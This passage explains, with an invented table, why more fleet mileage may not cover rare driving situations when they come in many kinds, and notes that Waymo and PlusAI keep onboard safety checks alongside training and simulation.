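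Scale also helps less if rare situations come in many kinds. The following invented example compares three worlds with different numbers of kinds. In each, the fleet has driven 271 million miles, and a rare situation of any kind arises once per 100,000 miles on average.

| Kinds of rare situation | Each kind arises once per | Kinds the fleet has never met | Fleet meets a new kind once per |
|---|---|---|---|
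| 100 | 10 million miles | 0 | almost never |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | about 67 | 1.5 million miles |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | about 7,600 | 130,000 miles |

The first row describes a world where more driving has already solved the problem of unfamiliar situations. In the last row's world, about three quarters of the rare situations the fleet meets are still new to it. Nobody knows which row is closest to real traffic, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to more cities, which suggests that the first row is too optimistic.

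Developers can use simulation to look for new kinds of situations before the cars meet them, aided by adversarial testing or disagreement between networks. But the companies that train on the most traffic still don't rely on training alone. PlusAI uses self-play to run its truck planner through difficult encounters millions of times, but keeps its Guardrails check. Waymo calls its own onboard check "non-negotiable". Such a check can keep a car out of a closed lane only if its input shows that the lane is closed.
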